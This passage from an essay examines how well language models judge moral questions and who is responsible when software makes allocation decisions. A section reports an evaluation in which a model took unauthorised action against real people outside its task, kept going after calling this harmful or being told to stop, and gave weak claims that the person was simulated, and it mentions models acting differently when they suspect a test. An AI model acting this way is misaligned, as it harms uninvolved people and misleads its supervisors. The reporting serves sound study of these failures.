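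A high rating for a model's moral advice may partly reflect its politeness and familiarity with philosophy. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models recognised the standard philosophical dilemmas and could describe the debates about them. They also apologised for their limitations and praised the question, which can make it hard to distinguish moral analysis from trained politeness. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. This may raise ratings, because most people find advice wiser when it fits what they already believe.

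Zhu and Lazar tried to measure the content of the reasoning instead, using a benchmark in which philosophers had written 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma. Three leading models had met only about 70% of the criteria in their open-ended answers. When asked to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, the same models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. They had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite those criteria, and the average score of 13 models, including these two, rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

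These models seem able to identify which considerations matter, but how well they decide is less clear. Even a very small model scored 89 on the rewritten test, which suggests that the test had become easy, and AI models both rewrote and marked it. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that no people took the same test, so nobody knows whether a score of 70 is better or worse than a person's. They add that the method can't properly check whether a recommendation follows from the analysis.

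Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models choose as people do by giving several models the same choices between kidney patients that people had made in the survey by Freedman and colleagues. The models agreed with people about the two most and two least preferred kinds of patient. For those in between, many models gave light drinking more weight than youth, while people did the reverse. In a separate set of 14 choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2–6.2% of the models' answers. So if people are split 60 to 40 over a type of case, a hospital that always follows one model may give the kidney to the same kind of patient every time.

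Those models are now old, but some of the same rigidity appears elsewhere. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, discusses tests based on the Moral Machine, an online study of whom people think a self-driving car should spare. Larger models come close to people's average preferences but apply them almost without exception, and how closely they match people's answers varies with the language of the question.

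Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 19 versions of 12 newer models, including some models both with and without extended reasoning. People and models rated how responsible patients were for their behaviour when they had damaged their health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly. The average ratings were nearly the same, at 4.42 for people and 4.43 for models on a five-point scale. When one such patient and one with no harmful habits needed the same kidney, 67.6% of people gave it to the patient without the habit, and most of the rest chose at random. The models that used extended reasoning gave it to that patient only 9.4% of the time, and the others 24.7%. Nearly all the versions usually chose at random. The models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

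The older models had hardly ever chosen to toss a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attributed the difference to the scenario, in which the patients differed only in the behaviour.

The newer models disagreed with most of the participants, but Hosseini and colleagues don't say who was right, since there is no consensus that patients' behaviour should count. If Narayanan and colleagues are right that no committee would want to set a penalty for drinking, a model that treats the two patients equally may be closer to a policy that officials could defend in public. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models' moral values differ more from those of a representative human sample as the models become more capable. That could be a warning or an improvement, and measuring agreement doesn't show which. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that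 models, unlike the general public, strongly reject harming some people to help others while highly endorsing equal concern for everyone, a position many philosophers would consider respectable.

Some mistakes can be detected even in contested cases, where there is no agreed answer. If a model changes its verdict because of an irrelevant detail, at least one verdict must be wrong. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They also cite Cheung and colleagues, who found amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions. Both results count against using such a model as a fixed, impartial process, at least until someone has tested it on the kind of case it will handle.

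### When a model's conduct doesn't match its judgement

These studies mostly test a model's judgements about what ought to happen. An agency that delegates a decision also needs the model to act on those judgements, and evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, suggests that it may not. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people unconnected to the test, though no harm resulted.

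Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They gave the model up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person affected was real and not part of the exercise. With about four of them, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that continuing would be harmful and outside its task. But when the researchers let it keep working, it continued in every run, even with all 16. When they explicitly told it not to, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often took the action in circumstances where they said it would harm real people.

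Mythos 5 often justified its conduct by claiming, on poor grounds, that the person was simulated. A supervisor who relied on the model's explanation might therefore have seen nothing to object to. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only cybersecurity tasks, so the size of the gap in medicine or relief work is unknown. Some newer models behaved better, but the improvement is hard to interpret because they also more often suspected that their conduct was being tested.

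The finding that a model's actions can contradict its stated moral judgements is a bigger problem for delegation than for advice. If a dispatcher asks a model which settlement should come first, its stated judgement is what she wants. If she lets it run the depot for a week, its answers to questions about fairness are weak evidence of what it will do when a fair plan conflicts with finishing the task. Her agency would have to test the model's conduct over whole weeks of simulated work. An ordinary route planner doesn't have this problem because it gives no moral opinions, although its formula may still fail to match its makers' aims.

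### The people who would actually decide

Hosseini and colleagues note that people also act against their own moral judgement, usually because of self-interest or pressure from the situation. Reiter and colleagues report that Formosa and Ryan answer the objection that nobody can agree on which ethics to give a machine by pointing out that human decision-makers have the same disagreements, so we should judge machines by the consequences of using them. If we rejected machines for falling short of a perfectly wise judge, we would have to reject every human dispatcher too.

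A machine should be compared with whoever would otherwise make the decision. Suppose a supply depot goes through its old records and counts the plans that everyone now agrees were bad, such as sending the truck to a place that had already received supplies. Its planning software produced a bad plan on 8 days out of 100, a rested dispatcher on 5, and the same dispatcher at the end of a double shift on 15. On these figures, the depot should let the dispatcher plan the morning trips and the software plan the late ones. If the depot can afford a second dispatcher, though, a rested person could plan the late trips too, and the case for the software would depend on cost.

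The manager needs to know more than the rates. The dispatcher's bad plans may affect different settlements, while the software's may all affect the hamlet at the top of the valley because the software's map has the road wrong. Every other depot that uses the program could have a similar fault. The comparison also covers only the plans that people agree were bad. In the kidney studies, the human answers came from survey participants. The doctors and committees who would otherwise allocate the organs might choose differently from both the public and the models.

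Allen and colleagues rightly compared the liver score with the regional arrangement it replaced, and the fall in deaths on the waiting list is a strong reason to prefer the score. A 31-year-old on the list could reply that the service had another alternative, which was to use software with a better formula once it had the data to build one.

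## Whether responsibility can be handed to a machine

According to an old rule of management, you can delegate authority but not responsibility. Hodder Education's *Ethics and delegation* takes this to mean that a boss who delegates is still responsible for everything that happens. EBSCO's *Delegation* describes a leader who assigns both authority and responsibility for particular tasks but keeps ultimate accountability for the outcomes. The two sources differ on whether responsibility can be delegated because they use the word in different senses.

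Suppose the manager of the relief depot asks the dispatcher to plan the trips. The dispatcher now has a forward-looking responsibility to plan them well, while the manager keeps her duty to check that the work gets done. Whether she remains accountable to the agency depends on its rules, which the agency could change. Liability is even easier to transfer, because a contract or an insurance policy can make someone else pay. Blameworthiness can't be transferred, because it depends on what each person did and knew. The manager can't escape blame for her own conduct by pointing to the dispatcher, and the dispatcher's carelessness doesn't by itself make her blameworthy.

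The rule therefore holds for the duty to supervise, and for accountability wherever an organisation has chosen to apply it, but it is false if it means that the boss deserves blame for everything.

People in charge can exploit confusion about who is responsible. According to LSE's *Principals, agents and passing the buck* (2021), Britain's Foreign Secretary, Dominic Raab, blamed the intelligence services for misjudging the fall of Afghanistan, although his own department had warned of a rapid Taliban advance. The services may well have been wrong, but that didn't excuse him for missing his own department's warning.

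### A commander, an employer and two farmers

A commander tells a sergeant to clear a road by dawn and lets him choose the method. The sergeant fires on a farmhouse without checking whether anyone is inside, and kills a family. He is to blame for the deaths. The army may also hold the commander accountable, because commanders answer for their units, but she is to blame only for her own faults, such as setting a deadline that left no time to check. An employer is in a similar position, though vicarious liability usually means only that the employer has to pay damages for what an employee did.

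The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a different kind of delegation, in which a legal authority serves people by doing their moral reasoning for them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) illustrates this with two farmers in dispute over a common field. Both want a fair division but disagree about what fairness requires, so they go to an arbitrator and accept the verdict in place of their own reasoning. If the arbitrator merely told them to divide the field fairly, they would still disagree about how to do it.

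The farmers no longer have to work out a fair division, and if a neighbour asks why the boundary runs where it does, they can properly refer the question to the arbitrator. They are still responsible for choosing arbitration and for choosing this arbitrator. The arrangement is acceptable because only the two of them stand to lose and both consented. It also helps that the arbitrator can defend the verdict, or take the blame if a bribe influenced it.

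### The hospital managers

Di Nucci denies that people lose any responsibility by delegating to a machine. In Danaher's version of one of his examples, a hospital's managers have to decide how much to spend on treating different illnesses, and they let software decide. Suppose it gives £7 million to cancer screening and £3 million to dialysis, and the dialysis unit has to turn patients away. The argument then goes roughly like this:

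1. If the managers had divided the money themselves, they would be responsible for the division.
2. Leaving it to software is also a way of settling how to divide the money, and the managers chose it.
3. Choosing one way of settling the question instead of another doesn't reduce their responsibility for the result.
4. So they are as responsible as if they had divided the money themselves.

If the software is faulty, its manufacturer may also be responsible. Di Nucci accepts that several parties can share responsibility after delegation, but this doesn't make the managers any less responsible.

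The managers might object that they had no control over the figures. But on Gong's (2025) account, they had control earlier and gave it up. Where nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, Gong assigns responsibility primarily to people whose voluntary actions made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally. The personal benefit requirement looks out of place here. Managers who expected the software only to improve patient care wouldn't meet it, yet the dialysis patients would have just as good a claim to an explanation from them.

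Danaher thinks some responsibility is probably lost when a decision is delegated. He argues that the decision to delegate is somewhat separate from the choice the delegate then makes, and that either can be justified when the other is not. For example, the farmers may be right to go to arbitration even if the arbitrator then divides the field badly.

This defeats step 3 as far as blame is concerned. Suppose the software left out 40 dialysis patients because of a fault that years of trials hadn't revealed. Managers who relied on it might not deserve blame, though they would if they had overlooked the same patients while skimming the file themselves. The managers are still answerable, despite the comparison with arbitration. The patients, unlike the farmers, never agreed to accept the verdict, and a budgeting program can't defend it, so the managers have to explain to patients why the dialysis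 unit is full.

Danaher also thinks that anyone who appreciates how hard such choices are should be slow to blame the managers for delegating them. That is good advice, but it applies equally to managers who divide the money themselves, so it doesn't show that delegating changes anything.

His most radical reply rejects step 1. It is often unfair, he argues, to expect anyone to take responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice, so the managers had none to lose. If he is right, though, they have none whichever way they decide, and delegation still makes no difference. The reply also covers only part of what can go wrong. Choosing between screening and dialysis may well be tragic, but leaving out 40 patients is simply an error. Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable. (He also argues that some of the resulting gaps in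 responsibility are welcome, which depends on what making these choices does to people.)

So the managers may deserve less blame than if they had divided the money badly themselves, but they still have to justify the result and correct it, and an account of delegation needs to allow for both.

### People who deploy and people who design

Porter uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's distinction between whether a harm is attributable to someone and whether they are blameworthy for it. A harm is attributable to someone if it gives us a basis for judging them morally, even if we then judge that they are not blameworthy.

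In one of Porter's cases, David manages a care home that uses robots to help residents stand up. The robots adapt to each person's preferences. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot lift too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. Nobody was controlling the robot at that moment, and nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

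Philosophers often trace responsibility for lapses of control back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink. Porter traces Tom's injury back to the decision to delegate the lifting. David took part in that decision by putting the robots to work, and others took part by designing the robots, setting their limits and approving them for this purpose. Porter calls all of these people principals, the usual word for people on whose behalf an agent acts, and attributes the injury to all of them.

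Under Porter's strict test, principals deserve blame if they were negligent, if they weighed only the likelihood and severity of harm and left out moral values, or if the system's purpose didn't justify exposing people to the risk. The robots helped the residents and spared the staff exhausting work, and gerontologists and physical therapists had helped to develop them, so perhaps nobody is to blame for Tom's injury. If the home had bought the same robots, with the same risk, only to dismiss half its night staff, somebody might be to blame.

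This account fits a machine built for one job. But a hospital could use a general-purpose language model to divide its budget, and the model's developer may never have approved it for that kind of task. The developer would then be a principal only in a loose sense, and the hospital would be responsible for most of what Porter asks of designers.

### Giving the machine a share

Porter believes that only people are responsible for what today's systems do, but that a future system might learn to act out of genuine concern for others and would then bear some minimal responsibility. Several authors think a machine can share responsibility without meeting such a high standard.

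Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that moral agency doesn't require a mind. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024) quotes a passage in which they propose an ethics that can rest on accountability and censure instead of punishment and reward. Censuring a machine would mean correcting it. According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, Floridi's theory gives people a duty to monitor AI systems and to modify, disconnect or delete them when necessary, and systems that are autonomous enough share that duty. But deleting a dangerous program is sensible whether or not the program is a moral agent, just as it is sensible to fell a dangerous tree.

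Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that responsibility is a role that societies assign because it encourages good behaviour. A machine can fill part of such a role. People design, oversee and update the system, and the system carries out its tasks ethically. The paper takes its example from Basti and Vitiello, who require a system to have ethical guidelines built into its learning and to assess its decisions ethically before acting. A program that trades on financial markets, for instance, would maximise profit subject to clauses about where the money comes from and where it goes.

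Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues set blame aside and leave ultimate responsibility with people. The machine therefore receives something closer to a job than to a duty it could be blamed for neglecting. If the trading program invests in a firm it should have avoided, the engineers will repair it and the bank will answer to the regulator, just as they would if nobody had called the program responsible.

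Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University, also favours sharing responsibility. EMSNow reports that Noh accepts that AI systems lack consciousness, intention and full control over their behaviour, and often can't explain what they did, but argues that people and AI agents still share a duty to deal with the harm these systems cause, even when nobody intended or expected it. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (Noh, 2025) combines the results of psychological experiments and finds that people often already talk as if responsibility is shared. They treat some AI systems as moral agents without crediting them with consciousness or free will, and they extend responsibility to the users, programmers and manufacturers, even when they don't think those people acted wrongly.

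People don't seem to think that a machine's share of responsibility cancels anyone else's, which is some reassurance to those who worry that managers will blame software for their own decisions. That doesn't show they are right. A programmer who did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen the harm may owe an explanation or a repair, but the knowledge condition rules out blame.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses a more direct precedent, the companies that many of us already hold responsible. List counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent the world, states that set its goals, and a capacity to act on both. Social scientists can't explain what firms and nation states do without treating them as agents of this kind. List takes this as provisional evidence that they are. Some AI systems meet the same conditions.

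In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible, as well as its staff. A similar gap in responsibility could arise with AI if the people who operate, own, regulate and design a system all act conscientiously and it still does harm. Each of them is responsible for doing their own part properly. But a designer isn't automatically responsible for everything the system does, just as parents aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do.

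List holds that bearing responsibility requires moral agency, which is more demanding than intentional agency. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the corporate model altogether because they think companies and AI agents differ too much. List does concede that a company can't act unless some of its members act, while an AI system may run with little or no human input.

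That difference seems to be a bigger problem for List's argument than he allows. A fine changes how a ferry company behaves because its shareholders dislike losing money and its directors dislike losing their jobs. Some of them may also read the inquiry's report and see that they did wrong. A system that runs without people has nobody inside it to dislike a penalty or to see that they did wrong.

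### Can an optimiser respond to a norm?

Someone who blames a sergeant assumes that he could have seen why it was wrong to open fire, and that he can take the blame to heart. Opponents of machine responsibility deny that a machine can do either. A stronger argument, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that machines don't perform actions at all and so have nothing to be accountable for. This argument relies on defining AI as a support system and assuming that a person determines the outcome most of the time. That description fits software that advises a dispatcher, but not software that sends the truck itself.

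Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, claims to prove that a large class of AI systems can't respond to norms, however capable they become. The core of the argument has three premises:

1. To be governed by norms, a system must treat some limits as absolute, and it must have an alarm, separate from its ordinary reasoning, that stops it when it is about to cross one.
2. Maximising a single number determines everything done by a language model that engineers have trained on people's ratings.
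3. A system of that kind can't have absolute limits, because the number turns every value into a weight. It can't stop either, because it always goes on to the highest-scoring output.

Sarma concludes that these models are instruments and that people bear all the responsibility for them. If so, there is no responsibility gap, because the models were never partial agents that could bear some of the responsibility.

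The third premise is false as it stands. In Sarma's illustration, accuracy is worth 100 points and the user's satisfaction 10, and the model gives up accuracy whenever it can get 101 points of satisfaction. This can't happen if satisfaction is capped at 10. Software can also rank aims without adding them up, as Freedman and colleagues' kidney program does when it uses scores only to break ties. That program never gives up a transplant for better scores, which counters Sarma's objection that such rankings conceal a point at which the first aim becomes tradeable. Machines can also be built to stop. Airliner autopilots commonly disconnect when their instruments contradict each other, whereas the autopilot Sarma describes keeps flying smoothly.

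Sarma's better reply is that a fixed limit is only a rule. A planner that never leaves a settlement without water for two days still doesn't understand why thirst matters. If a village's well turns salty overnight and the data still list the village as supplied, the planner will route deliveries past it. This is a good reason to deny that route planners respond to norms, but it doesn't show that no system trained by optimisation ever could.

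For language models, the argument depends mainly on its second premise, which conflates how engineers train a model with how it works afterwards. Training adjusts the model so that its answers earn high scores. In ordinary use, the model calculates no such score and typically picks its words partly at random from probabilities it has learned. Sarma replies that those probabilities are a product of maximisation. Yet Sarma relies on a similar distinction to exempt people from the argument. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but the mechanisms it produced follow their own logic and can override the pursuit of reward. Training may have produced nothing comparable in today's models, but researchers would have to examine the models to find out, because knowing that an optimiser shaped them isn't enough to tell.

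Even the first premise is too strong. A dispatcher can take promises seriously without treating them as absolute, and would then break a promise to one village if doing so saved ten lives in another. Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control requires a capacity to respond to reasons, and a good reason, such as a promise, can be outweighed by a stronger one.

So the proof fails, although its conclusion may be true of current models. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 could label an action harmful and still take it. We would blame a person for that because we assume that people can act on what they judge to be right. It isn't clear how far the model's judgement and conduct are connected.

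It is also hard to punish a machine. Engineers can retrain or delete a system to protect others, but a punishment has to matter to whoever undergoes it. If nothing matters to the planner, deleting it does not punish it. The planner might produce a fluent apology in its chat window, but the sister of the man who died in the hamlet could reasonably regard it as worthless. This objection would weaken if a machine became conscious, which List regards as very hypothetical. People would then also have to consider what they owed the machine.

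### A defendant by convention

A court could still treat a machine as a defendant. Maritime law does this with ships, as Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. A claimant can sue the ship itself and have the authorities arrest it. If the owners don't appear, the court can order the sale of the ship or its cargo to pay what is due. The law allows this because the ship is in port while its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks the ship is guilty.

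Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers to solve practical problems. Because a society can confer some of these without the others, it could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or supposing that it is conscious. They are thinking especially of agents without owners, such as one that might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner's death. If it did harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

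Another proposed model comes from Roman law, which let a slave owner set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A modern version would require AI agents to hold capital or insurance to cover the damage they might cause.

Making software a legal person with its own compensation fund can leave victims worse off when the owner is known. Suppose a hospital's budgeting software has a £2 million fund and makes an error that causes patients £5 million of harm. If the fund caps what anyone owes, the patients bear £3 million of losses that the hospital might otherwise have had to cover. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the hospital pay whatever the fund doesn't, but then the software's personhood adds little that compulsory insurance wouldn't provide.

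Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent could also escape sanctions by copying itself and getting new credentials, much as the people behind a failed company can start another to avoid its debts. They suggest keeping a permanent record of which agent created which, or letting an agent operate only under a supervisor who would share the consequences. They also cite the argument that an agent with property has something to lose, so the threat of a fine can deter it. That works only if the agent's goals depend on its money. Such an agent would avoid conduct that courts penalise, but it might not understand why that conduct was wrong.

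List suggests a similar fallback, in which regulators would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or somebody has accepted liability in advance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical challenges and the other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a transfer agreement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there is an independent reason to hold a group responsible. Such an agreement settles who compensates the patients, but signing it doesn't make the signatory blameworthy for what the software did.

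If an agent has no owner, seizing its assets may be the best remedy available. The hospital's software has an owner. If the managers registered it as a legal person, a court could take its £2 million, but the dialysis patients would still want the managers to explain why they had left the decision to it.

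## The argument that delegation leaves no one responsible

The dialysis patients can demand an explanation from the hospital's managers, but it is harder to say whether anyone deserves blame for what the software did. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody deserves blame for what some machines do.

Matthias starts from the way we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. An operating manual passes control of a device from the manufacturer to the user by describing how the device behaves. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

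No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adjust themselves to the flow of people. One day a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer didn't choose the settings that caused the delay, because the lift had changed them while running. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed all such mistakes beforehand, because the lifts learn by trial and error. They have to make some errors to improve, even if an engineer can prove that their overall performance will approach the best possible.

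The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Learning systems sometimes produce outcomes that their makers and users could neither control nor foresee.
3. So the makers and users don't deserve blame for those outcomes.
4. The system itself can't deserve blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame for them.

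Matthias assumes that the machine can't deserve blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* challenges that assumption. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) rejects the responsibility gap on other grounds, but defends the assumption for present machines because nothing matters to them, which also makes them hard to punish. Even a capacity to suffer wouldn't be enough to make a machine blameworthy, since a dog feels pain and we still don't hold it responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

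If the argument is sound, society must either give up learning machines or accept harms for which nobody is to blame. Matthias considers giving them up unrealistic, because simpler programs can't explore planets or control traffic well enough. Having an expert check every decision isn't a general solution either. One example is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were there to check its results, nobody would need the program. Blaming people for what they couldn't control would be unjust, so Matthias concludes that morality and the law both have to change.

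### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007) reached a more drastic conclusion about war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so because it has calculated, say, that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken them for fighters. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the aircraft made the decision.

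Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Like List, he compares them to the parents of grown-up children. Commanding officers are responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but this weapon, unlike a shell, selects its own target. The more it really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Punishing the weapon would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that we found morally compelling.

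To argue for a ban, Sparrow adds the premise that a war is just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Sparrow argues that respect for enemy soldiers requires someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill them. Otherwise we treat them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Courts also can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. On this view, a weapon is unacceptable if by its nature it typically leaves no one responsible for the deaths it causes, but an occasional accident doesn't make it unacceptable.

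Requiring an officer to approve each strike would help, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster. The requirement would also leave part of the problem unsolved, since a pilot who approves a target may be relying on software that labelled it hostile, much as the depot's dispatcher relied on a screen that showed full shelves.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to deserve punishment. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, just like handing a learner the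 car keys and staying at home.

This deals with weapons that aren't fit for the job. A weapon that is fit for it may still occasionally kill the wrong people, and Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for those deaths. They think ordinary engineering leaves the same gap. An engineer builds a bridge to a required degree of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If a once-in-300-years rainstorm sweeps the bridge away, people may die without anyone being at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. Similarly, if a malaria drug makes a few patients hallucinate, the company that sells it may owe them compensation, but it doesn't deserve blame if the drug is reliable enough.

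Simpson and Müller accept a responsibility gap only if an autonomous weapon exposes civilians on the other side to less risk of wrongful death than human soldiers would, and only if that risk is as low as the technology allows. Reducing the total number of deaths is not enough, and the first condition can rule out the option with the fewest deaths. Suppose the relief depot serves a camp of 9,000 people and hill hamlets with a total of 1,000. The table gives each person's risk of dying in one season because supplies don't arrive.

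| | Risk in the camp | Risk in the hamlets | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Planner A | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 500 | 5 |
| Planner B | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,250 | 5.8 |

Planner A saves the most lives but doubles the risk for people in the hamlets, who could reasonably reject it. Planner B makes everyone safer than they were with the dispatcher. If the depot uses planner B and nobody can make a safer one, some people will still die, but no one will be at fault, and on this view that is tolerable.

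Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they think the comparison with bridges nearly assumes what it needs to prove. Engineers have settled standards of care for bridges. It is disputed whether anyone can set similar standards for a system whose behaviour depends on manufacturers, programmers and users and may surprise all of them. In the depot case, this would be hard. Planner B lowers expected deaths in the hamlets from 1 to 0.8 a season, and the agency would need roughly a hundred seasons of records to distinguish that difference from chance. It would have to rely on simulations instead, which may leave out the surprises that worry people.

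### Four kinds of gap

Matthias's argument is about blame, but people who complain that nobody is responsible may mean something else. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and each can arise when software allocates scarce goods.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a harm | A planner that keeps learning sends a clinic's insulin elsewhere, and nobody could have predicted or prevented it |
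| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain to each other what they did and why | A surgeon can't tell a patient why the software ranked someone else above her for a liver |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | A family loses its welfare benefits, and the contractor that runs the software won't disclose the reason |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation people need to fulfil their duties | An engineer reduces a planner's fuel use and never asks which villages now wait longer |

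Moral accountability in this sense is close to answerability, and active responsibility is a form of forward-looking responsibility.

Only the culpability gap follows from Matthias's premises, and the others can occur with software that does not learn. The UK's liver score is a formula written by people, yet Sarah Meredith found that her doctors knew little about it. The welfare example also has real counterparts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes how contractors in some American states could not or would not explain the failures of their systems for allocating benefits. They add that automation moves discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts whom the public never sees. A state could cause much the same problems with a simple program and a restrictive contract.

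Closing one responsibility gap may leave another open. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) points out that explaining a decision doesn't mean anyone is to blame for it, and doubts that problems with such different causes should share a name. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would address these problems together by designing systems for meaningful human control, so that both the machines and the people around them respond to the relevant human reasons.

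### Foreseeing that something will go wrong

Matthias himself says that learning systems inevitably make errors, so their makers can foresee that errors will happen, though not which ones. Suppose an agency's planning system sends one truck in 2,000 to the wrong place. If the agency sends out 10,000 trucks a year, it should expect about five misdirected trucks, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. The agency can't predict which settlement will go short, but it would be odd for it to claim that the failure was unforeseeable.

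Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote, where he argues that statistics on how well most lifts perform don't guarantee against errors and so don't settle who is responsible. But blame doesn't depend on a guarantee. Someone who fires a rifle through a hedge beside a busy path doesn't know whom the bullet will hit, and it will probably hit nobody. If it kills a walker, the shooter can't use the fact that he couldn't predict who would be hit as an excuse.

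Unlike the agency, the shooter had no good reason to take the risk. Five bad trips may be an excellent record if the dispatchers used to make fifty. So Matthias is wrong that unpredictability by itself excuses the makers, but it doesn't follow that someone is always to blame. Whether the makers are to blame depends on whether they were right to take the risk and did enough to reduce it.

Matthias describes a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a child. Nobody expected the galloping, but a company that lets a robot change the way it moves around a family's home can foresee collisions. Tom's injury by the care-home robot, when a lawnmower happened to be running, was harder to anticipate even in general terms. The robot's designers knew that a machine strong enough to lift people could hurt them, but that knowledge was too general to help them decide what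 to fix.

### Choosing to switch the machine on

Makers and users also have more control than the argument suggests. They decide whether to use the system, where to use it and how long to test it. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without warning buyers of the dangers, but adds that no safer system may have been available. The relief agency can't use that excuse, because it planned its trips with a map and a telephone until last month.

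Engineers can also stop a system's learning before they install it, and then test the fixed version. Matthias thinks useful systems have to keep learning while in use, which is plausible for lifts in a tower that hosts a different conference every week. But language models don't usually change their internal settings while people use them. Freezing a system removes one source of surprises but not all of them, since even a fixed neural network stores what it has learned in a form that nobody can read directly.

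An officer who controls only whether to launch a weapon can still be to blame for what it attacks. Sparrow would reply that controlling the launch is different from controlling the attack. He is right, but her blame can come from the earlier decision, as a drunk driver's does. If she sends a poorly tested weapon into a town, her decision is wrong because it risks civilian deaths, so she is responsible for those deaths if they happen.

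Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges defenders of this argument to say what conduct a machine's autonomy would excuse. If an engineer builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders, she is obviously to blame because she was careless, even though she couldn't control or predict what it did. Anyone who uses such a machine to cause harm on purpose is also to blame. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone involved has taken due care. The excused conduct would have to be blameless when an autonomous machine causes the harm but blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused it. Königs doesn't deny that such conduct exists but thinks that nobody has yet described it.

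If everyone involved took due care, there may be no one to blame when an autonomous system fails. The same is normally true of ordinary machines, but due care requires a different amount of testing and supervision for an autonomous system.

### An old problem

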